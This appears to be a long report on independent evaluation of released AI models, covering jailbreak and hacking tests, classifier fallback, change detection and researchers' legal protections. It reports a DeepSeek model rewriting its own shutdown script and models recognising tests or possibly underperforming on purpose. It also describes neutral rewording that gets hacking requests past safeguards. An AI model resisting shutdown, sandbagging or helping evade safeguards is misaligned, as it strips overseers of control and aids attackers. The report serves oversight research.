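FAR.AI ran all its attacks through DeepSeek's official API, on servers that DeepSeek controls. DeepSeek could have blocked the old jailbreak prompt, which was already public, or trained V4-Pro to resist it before release. Struppek and colleagues treat the jailbreak as a danger of open weights because nobody can patch downloaded copies. That is true, but it doesn't explain FAR.AI's result through the API. The result also suggests that DeepSeek's earlier figures for R1 with a filter are a poor guide to what paying API customers could get from V4-Pro.

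### CAISI's mixed findings on GLM-5.2

CAISI's 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was less one-sided than its report on DeepSeek. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June and published no results for safeguards, hijacking or hacking ability. As with R1, there was no developer claim to check, so outsiders had to supply the first evidence.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one, but the model still refused most requests. The jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

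However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model works through many steps to exploit real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to respond to how a request sounds, so an attacker who describes the work neutrally may not need a jailbreak. This is a hard problem for any developer, because people who defend software ask for the same work. But the result also means that a benchmark of openly malicious requests can make safeguards look much stronger than they are.

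GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI graded how readily the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

Resistance to hijacking was GLM-5.2's strongest area. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none ever succeeded. An automated system that tailored attacks to the model eventually succeeded, but it needed more attempts than on the other open-weight models and fewer than on the American closed models. R1-0528 had done poorly the year before, but these results are good evidence that a Chinese open-weight model can resist hijacking fairly well. CAISI also deserves credit for publishing a finding that did not suit its political sponsors.

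CAISI was unusually clear about what it had compared. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as a company that downloaded the model might, but tested the American models with their public safeguards on. It warned that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially for safeguards. It also called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it had used only prompts and had not tried to remove the model's refusals.

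The timing was a bigger limitation, because CAISI published its findings about a month after Z.ai released the weights. If CAISI had found something alarming, Z.ai could have done nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

### The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights came out

A developer can avoid this problem by releasing an open-weight model in two steps, first as a service on its own servers and later as a download. Outsiders can then test the model while the developer can still withhold the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July.

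AISI and CAISI tested K3 together during the interval and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, which lets the attacker take it over. K3 never did this, while the most capable models did it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

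The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was easier to attack than a real one, since nobody was defending it and its builders had built in a route through it.

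K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

UK AISI and CAISI mostly emphasized how far K3 was behind the leading models. That helps in judging the state of the technology, but GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for a decision about releasing weights. The leading American models run behind filters, and their developers can ban attackers. K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable hacking model that people could download. Releasing K3's weights would therefore give attackers something they did not already have, even though stronger models existed.

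The assessment was also narrow. Moonshot's way of hosting K3 limited the testers to a selection of hacking tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They published nothing on biological weapons, hijacking or deceptive behaviour. By AISI's estimates of how long testing takes, eleven days is enough for little more than light automated tests.

Testing the hosted version of a model can also mislead testers about the risks of releasing its weights. If Moonshot had run a strict filter against hacking requests, K3 would have looked harmless in these tests but become dangerous once people could run it without the filter. The testers could measure its abilities only because its safeguards were so permissive. They also could not modify K3 before its weights were released, so they could not find out how cheaply someone might remove the safeguards it did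 have.

A longer interval and access to the weights would fix some of this, but the interval works as a check only if a bad result can stop or delay the public release of the weights. Moonshot had set the release date before the assessment came out, and the weights appeared on 27 July as promised (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot released its technical report with them (The Decoder, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*), too late to help anyone testing the model in the interval. UK AISI and CAISI made no recommendation about the release and did not specify a result that would have made it unacceptable.

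Moonshot's decision to release K3 on schedule doesn't prove that it ignored the findings. It may have read that K3 was well behind the leading models and reasonably decided to go ahead. But when nobody has agreed to act on a test's results, it is hard to tell whether the test had any effect on the release.

A few weeks later, Z.ai came closer to using the time between announcement and release as a check. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. But Z.ai had announced the length of the delay in advance, and it released the weights on schedule.

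DeepSeek has since adopted a rule that addresses the main weakness. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy of 3 December that requires separate approvals for online and open-weight release, so a model approved for online release may not qualify for open-weight release. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with the leading closed models.

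About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that, in its tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. This difference is a reason for separate approvals, since the 12% figure would be a poor basis for releasing the weights. However, DeepSeek makes both approval decisions itself, so outside tests would affect them only if the company chose to consider the results.

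Network defenders had at least some warning about K3. Four days before anyone could download the model, they could read that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards would not stop someone from using it that way.

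## Whether the public version is the system the claim describes

People who download DeepSeek-R1 know which system they are testing and can choose whether to add a filter, but those who pay for Claude Fable 5 are testing a product made of several parts, most of which they can't see.

The underlying model writes most of the answers, and classifiers decide which requests and answers to block. SC Media reported that, for hacking, Fable 5's safeguards first screen the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. The developer can also give the model hidden instructions in a system prompt, and routing software can pass a request to a different model. The developer can change any of these parts without changing the product's name.

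A safety claim often concerns only one part of an AI system. Anthropic's judgement that its model cannot replace world-leading weapons specialists applies to the model with its safeguards off, while its claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak applies to the model and its safeguards together. An outsider who tests the public product gets a single result for all the parts together and has to work out which claim it bears on.

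### The June 2026 tests of Fable 5

Organisations that compare AI models had this problem as soon as Fable 5 came out. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that several could not get a clean measurement because the classifiers blocked some of their questions.

The response to a flagged question depended on how the evaluator reached the model. The API returned a refusal, or an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 if the evaluator had switched on the fallback. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

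Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on a test of real-world office work. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them.

Anthropic says fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could still be right, because most customers probably ask fewer science questions than these benchmarks contain. Outsiders can't check the figure, since only Anthropic sees all the sessions. Artificial Analysis had access before the release but still got the version with fallback, so early access did not let it test the model without fallback.

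The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a well-known set of abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because of Anthropic's data-retention rules.

### Two ways to score a blocked question

When a question is blocked, an evaluator can count the fallback model's answer or mark the question as a failure. Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, did both. The table combines its June results for Fable 5 with later results from its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

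| Test | Fallback answers counted | Blocked tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The choice barely affected Fable 5's overall score, but on GPQA Diamond it moved the model from 2nd place to 94th.

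Counting fallback answers measures what a customer receives when the fallback is on. This is useful for deciding whether to buy Fable 5 and for testing a safety claim about the whole product, such as a claim about how much harmful help a user can get from whichever model answers.

Counting blocked questions as failures measures what a customer can get from Fable 5 itself. This scoring is suitable for testing Anthropic's claim that the classifiers keep the model's hacking abilities from the public, and a low score supports that claim. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, which is evidence for the claim when people ask directly. This result doesn't show how well the classifiers resist an attack, because Vals AI was not trying to get past them.

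Neither score shows how good the underlying model is at science. If both GPQA Diamond scores come from the same answers, the 37.6-point gap comes from questions that Opus 4.8 got right after the classifiers blocked Fable 5. In that case, the classifiers blocked between 38% and 44% of the test, and Fable 5 got at least 89% of the remaining questions right. It might have done better or worse on the blocked questions than on the rest.

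The SRE Bench figures are even harder to summarize. Fable 5.1 needed the fallback on 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores imply that it solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%, and that 32 of the other 195 were solved, or 16%. Its score is 11% if every fallback task counts as a failure, 23% if successes with the fallback count, and 42% if only the tasks it handled alone are included.

For Agents' Last Exam, the evaluators also compared models only on tasks that Fable 5 had handled alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. Of the three comparisons, this is the fairest between the models themselves but the least useful for assessing safety, because it leaves out the tasks that the classifiers flagged as dangerous.

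Fallback can make the results of a jailbreak test misleading in the same way. If Fable 5's classifiers correctly flag a request but Opus 4.8 then gives a harmful answer, the product has still helped the attacker. A tester who doesn't record which model answered could attribute the failure to the wrong part of the system.

### What Anthropic changed after June

Anthropic has since changed Fable's safeguards several times, at first without changing the model's name. When it put Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July after the recall, it added a new hacking classifier. It warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

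Outsiders could measure the effect. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on a software engineering benchmark after its return, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Almost all of the loss was on debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a separate test of professional office tasks for agents, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. This pattern fits Anthropic's warning, though Mercor could not turn off the new classifier to confirm that it caused the drop.

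In August, Anthropic also retrained the biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had blocked almost all biology questions at launch, and the new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. By then, the newer Opus 5 was answering the blocked questions.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users could now search for software flaws with it, but not write exploits for them, and that people using Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the hacking safeguards. The model still refused some biology work, and LatchBio found that on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had started its analysis. The median mid-analysis refusal came after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands.

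The current version, Fable 5.2, works much the same way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the apps label each answer with the model that wrote it, while API customers must set up the fallback themselves. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a tester's materials can trigger a block even when the request is harmless.

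Because of these changes, a test result for "Fable 5" means little without a date. Franco attacked the model in June and FAR.AI in mid-July, so they faced different hacking classifiers, although the model's name had not changed. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak is evidence about the July safeguards, and only indirectly about those Anthropic described at launch.

Developers, like outside testers, have to choose how to score blocked tasks. In its benchmark table for Fable 5.1, Anthropic scored them as zero on one test of computer use, but on most of the other tests it let an Opus model complete them. It disclosed this below the table and noted that the interventions probably lowered the scores.

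### What customers never see

The Anthropic system card for version 5.1 reports standard safety evaluations of Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than the public Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Mythos 5 did. Outsiders can't test this on Fable 5.1, because when a classifier blocks a request, they can't see whether the model itself would have refused it.

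**Versions for selected partners.** Anthropic claimed in its launch post that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without fallback. Anyone with both models could easily test this, but most customers have only one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedicine can now apply for Mythos. More people could therefore run the comparison, but most of those who might want to check Anthropic's claims are still excluded. Outsiders also can't confirm the company's statement that approved biologists get a version with only the biology safeguards relaxed.

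Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew partly on pilot use by the company's own staff. If a developer claims that a model rarely bypassed its approval rules during months of such use, an outsider could look for the same behaviour in the public version. They could not check how often it happened inside the company, where the model may have had different tools and permissions. Post-release testing also can't check claims about models that the developer never releases.

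Fable users see a summary of the model's reasoning, and Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the full text, with no fallback. The company says that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than Mythos 5 to talk itself into an action, for instance by reasoning that the situation is only a simulation. Testers would need to read the full reasoning to check that claim, because the same action can follow from good or bad reasoning. Anthropic has a plausible motive for hiding it, since competitors can use a model's reasoning to train copies without the safeguards, but the restriction also blocks honest testers.

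Publishing the weights removes most of these obstacles, but independent testers still could not check a claim about how the developer uses its models internally.

### How to detect a silent change

Anthropic announced the classifier changes of July and August, but developers don't always announce them. On its first day, Fable 5 had limits on AI research help that the people affected were not meant to notice. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the year Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that software developers said made it worse.

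Some changes are accidents that the company is slow to notice. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The same year, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts on three occasions, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them.

An outsider can look for changes by collecting answers at two times and using a statistical test to see whether they differ by more than chance. Suppose a tester sends 500 borderline biology requests in June and the product blocks 40. In July, it blocks 70 of another 500 drawn from the same pool. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur in only about one in 400 such comparisons.

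In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used a much cheaper and more sensitive signal, the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour and compared the average log probabilities over neighbouring periods. Even one small step of further training can shift these averages.

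Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, or whether they involved the models or just the hardware. The method also works only where the API returns these probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

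In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement. They searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. In one case, the hosting company's changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first word it produced.

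These monitors are better at finding changes to a model than changes to its safeguards. The letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a biology classifier, so a developer could replace the classifier without affecting the monitor's results. Monitoring safeguards requires borderline requests like those in the example above, which cost more and may get the tester's account banned.

### Checking an API against a reference copy

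When the weights are public, a tester can compare an API's answers with those of a copy they run themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers with a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights. A company hosting the model might have compressed it to save money or trained it further. Either change could affect the model's safety, so a bad result from a hosted version might not reflect the model Meta released.

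A host can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts to the API, then uses the reference copy to calculate how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it.

The surprise of one token is *s* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the reference copy gave it. At each position, the copy's probabilities also give the average surprise to expect, *H*, and its variance, σ². Adding these up over all the tokens in an answer gives a score:

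*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

If the advertised model wrote the answer, *z* should usually be close to zero. A large positive *z* means the answer contains too many words that the advertised model would have been unlikely to choose.

Honest hosts also differ in settings such as temperature, which shift all the scores together. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the 200 scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on this count, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which gave limits of 5 to 8 such answers in 200.

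On 26 endpoints they had classified as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. With answers of up to 400 tokens, the test detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. With answers of up to 30 tokens, the test detected it 42% of the time when it wrote 10% of them.

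The highest false-alarm rate for an honest endpoint, 6.9%, is acceptable for a single check, but weekly checks of that endpoint would produce a false alarm about once every 14 weeks. Most honest endpoints had far lower rates, and repeating the test after an alarm would help rule out false ones. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged a host that adds its own system prompt, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone has swapped the model.

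Hosts could also try to cheat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest host might recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. Ordinary prompts, like those Mei and colleagues used, make this harder.

The biggest limitation of monitoring is that nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a reference copy of Fable 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders can detect that a closed model has changed since their last test, but they can't tell whether the first version they tested was the one described in the system card. A change also isn't necessarily a safety problem, so cheap monitoring is most useful for showing when to rerun the expensive safety tests.

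### When the model recognises a test

Even if the developer changes nothing, the model may behave differently for a tester than for an ordinary user, because models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 often show signs of suspecting a test.

This also weakens most tests after release, because they are as artificial as tests before it, even though only a released model has real users. Kimi K3, for example, was already public when Agarwal tried invented scenarios on it, and its output often described them as tests. An API customer who writes a similar scenario for Fable 5 will have the same problem.

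A customer testing the public version may be worse off than a tester with pre-deployment access, who can sometimes read the model's full reasoning and discount a reassuring result if the reasoning shows that the model suspected it was being tested.

After release, millions of people give the model real work, and some will notice and report it if the model deletes their files or lies about having finished. Because the work is real, there is no test for the model to recognise. Developers get some of this evidence earlier from their own staff, but outsiders have to wait for release. User reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well, and a successful deception may never be reported.

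Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters most for claims about how it behaves unprompted. It can also matter for capability claims if the model deliberately does badly. It probably matters much less for claims about classifiers, which are separate systems that screen for dangerous content whether or not the main model detects a test.

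## What outside testers are permitted to do

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a closed model, but doing so usually breaks the developer's terms of use. The developer can then close the account or, in principle, sue. Someone who tests an open-weight model on their own computer faces less risk, because there is no account to close.

### Terms of use and account bans

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. The terms also let developers close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

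The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or refund, which can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars. Opening a new account is also hard because companies block credit cards and email addresses.

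Those findings date from early 2024, but OpenAI's revocation of Agarwal's API key shows that testers can still lose access. Enforcement is uneven: Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and in 2026 Franco was able to test Anthropic's models with thousands of harmful requests and publish the results.

The tests that researchers decide not to run may matter more than the bans. In informal conversations, researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder attacks than they would have liked, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models because they could download them. These conversations don't measure how many people the rules deterred, because they left out anyone who had given up on such research. But if these choices are common, testers are avoiding the most dangerous subjects and the most closely guarded models,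 where an independent check would be most useful.

Lawsuits are a more remote risk. In the United States, a developer could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Applying either law to attacks on AI models is complicated. As one sign that the risk is real, Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's argument, in response to a copyright suit by The New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made that argument in its own defence, which is different from suing a researcher.

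### ARC Prize and the 30-day rule

Some testers worry more about the developer keeping their data than about a ban. Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept all prompts to its Fable and Mythos models, and all their outputs, for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). It already kept consumers' data, so the change affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, whose data it had not stored before.

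Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. By default, its staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something harmful, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic may keep flagged material for longer than 30 days.

This rule was a problem for the ARC Prize Foundation, whose abstract puzzles are useful only if models have not seen them before. To test a closed model, the foundation has to send its private puzzles to the developer's servers, so it requires a zero-retention agreement with every provider it tests, according to its *ARC Prize Verified*. In June the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the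 puzzles.

Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission. ARC Prize could not verify this, and if its puzzles had leaked, it would have had to write new ones.

The dispute appears to be over. ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on the newer ARC-AGI-3. The scores are listed under the model's release date, so they don't show when the foundation ran the tests. Given its policy, the foundation presumably got a zero-retention agreement. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three benchmarks.

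Anthropic had changed its approach by early September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated monitoring still checks for misuse over time, but it sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

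In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) attributed the change to pressure from business customers. Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models, and in August OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Outside testers benefited from the change, but they could not have counted on getting it without demands from much bigger customers. The 30-day rule still applies to an organisation unless Anthropic has told it that it is eligible for an exception.

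Retention creates a different problem for testers who look for jailbreaks. They write requests that are meant to look dangerous, and automated monitoring is likely to flag these, so a developer could see a new attack and block it before the tester has finished measuring how well it works.

### Promises not to sue or ban researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two such promises, one not to sue these researchers and one not to suspend their accounts.

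Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would treat the research as authorised access, waive any terms of use that forbid it, and promise not to sue. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, hear appeals through a transparent process, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

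Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of the legal promise was that the developer should not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. The promise would not protect testers from criminal prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test, and a company cannot waive that law.

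*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposed three ways to handle flaws once someone finds them: a standard reporting form, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a centre to pass each report to every company affected. The centre is especially relevant to jailbreaks, since the same technique often works on several companies' models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have also looked at how far methods for reporting software flaws can help with AI safeguards, in a post AISI published in September 2025.

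Developers have adopted only parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, although Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear what this covered.

Anthropic's disclosure policy, which closed to new reports on 7 May, had a narrower safe harbour (Anthropic, 2026). The policy covered conventional flaws in Anthropic's websites and apps and excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", though the company welcomed reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address. Anthropic promised not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", had made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Longpre and colleagues had objected to almost the same condition two years earlier. HackerOne, which hosted the policy, also has a separate safe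 harbour for AI research, but Anthropic left that field empty in its entry. Anthropic has since moved these reports to a new programme, so this describes its position only as of the spring.

### Telling researchers from attackers

Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a careful test can look exactly like an attack. Anthropic justifies keeping data with the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. A researcher measuring an attack success rate may do the same.

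A developer often can't tell from the content of a request whether it comes from a legitimate tester or an attacker. Anthropic notes that security professionals routinely break into systems and write exploits, and that they differ from criminals in who they are and who authorised them. It therefore planned to have Fable 5 block such work, including red-teaming and bug bounties, until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

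Longpre and colleagues proposed two options. In the first, universities or nonprofits would approve researchers in advance and give them API keys that the developer could trace. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse by its own people. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. In the second, developers would keep their monitoring in place and let researchers appeal any action taken against them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the first option would achieve little if companies approved only a few partners or left out their critics.

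The case for promising not to sue testers is stronger than the case for promising not to suspend their accounts. A promise not to sue gives an attacker very little, because it protects only people who can show that they followed the rules. Protection from suspension is riskier, because suspending an account can stop an attack in progress. By the time an appeal panel finds that a researcher is fake, the model may already have given them a dangerous answer. Approving researchers in advance handles this risk better than appeals do.

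Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, requires participants to apply through HackerOne, create an account with a special email address, and use a free version of the model set aside for authorised testing. Developers can therefore identify legitimate testers who are willing to register, but it is less clear what those testers have to give up in return.

### Bug bounties and free publication

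In a bug bounty, the developer sets the terms. Anthropic's current programme covers universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers about biological threats. An earlier, invitation-only version paid up to $15,000 and also covered other high-risk subjects. The table compares the current programme with testing through an ordinary account and publishing the results.

| | Anthropic's biology bounty | Independent testing and publication |
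|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Anthropic supplies the harmful questions | The tester chooses |
| Access | Free, for accepted applicants | Paid, for anyone with an account |
| Reward | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | None from the developer |
| Risk of a ban | Low, because Anthropic has authorised the testing | Depends on the developer's terms and enforcement |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | The tester decides |

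The bounty has advantages for safety. Anthropic can fix a weakness before criminals hear of it, and the reward gives skilled people a reason to report what they find. Publishing a working universal jailbreak for biological weapons would be reckless, and most researchers presumably agree that the developer should hear about it first.

Anthropic's confidentiality rules allow participants to say that the programme exists and that they took part in it. Without permission, they may not describe a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed, the classifiers they tested or the questions they used. Anthropic may publish the data they submit. A developer with such a programme can announce that thousands of hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, and the testers would not be free to dispute it. Anthropic also has sole discretion over whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward, which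 leaves room for disagreement about what counts as universal.

Free publication lets readers judge the evidence, but it has the opposite bias because independent testers tend to publish their successes. Others can also learn an attack from a careless report. A fixed delay would avoid the worst problems of both approaches. Testers would report privately, give the developer time to respond, and then publish, leaving out details that would still be dangerous.

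Anthropic opened a second programme on HackerOne in the summer of 2026, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. The biology bounty did not pay for these. Anthropic announced the new programme together with a team that would monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The announcement did not specify any rewards or how long testers would have to wait before publishing.

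### The EU's rules on outside evaluators

European rules give some testers rights that an ordinary account or a bounty would not. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which was completed in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

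Measure 3.5 of that chapter is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. It applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, including the most capable ones. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The measure exempts models that qualify as similarly safe to one whose risks are already known to be acceptable.

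Signatories also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data or endanger the public, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

Access to a version with few safeguards would let evaluators check claims about a model's dangerous capabilities, which customers of a closed model mostly cannot do. But the code does not define an "adequate" number of evaluators, and developers choose them using criteria the developers publish themselves. The promise not to retaliate seems to cover only the evaluators that developers choose. Someone who opens an account to test the model would still depend on the terms of use.

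The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also test models itself. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge its compliance, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to test on its behalf. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for these models began on 2 August 2026.

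An outsider's test could help start such an evaluation. Suppose a university finds that a public model gives detailed help with a biological weapon. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel could cite the university's results, and the AI Office could then test the model with access the university lacked. A company that has built a product on the model can file a formal complaint and attach its own test results. An ordinary researcher has no such right and would have to persuade the panel or the Office to act. Article 92 does not require the Office to announce an evaluation, so the university might never learn whether its work had led to one.

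If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for answering a formal request with misleading information. These fines are for breaching the Act, which has no general rule against false safety claims in launch posts.

### False safety claims under Californian law

California has a narrow rule of this kind. SB 53, the law behind the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General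 can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, so a tester who finds that a developer made a false claim can't sue the developer under this law.

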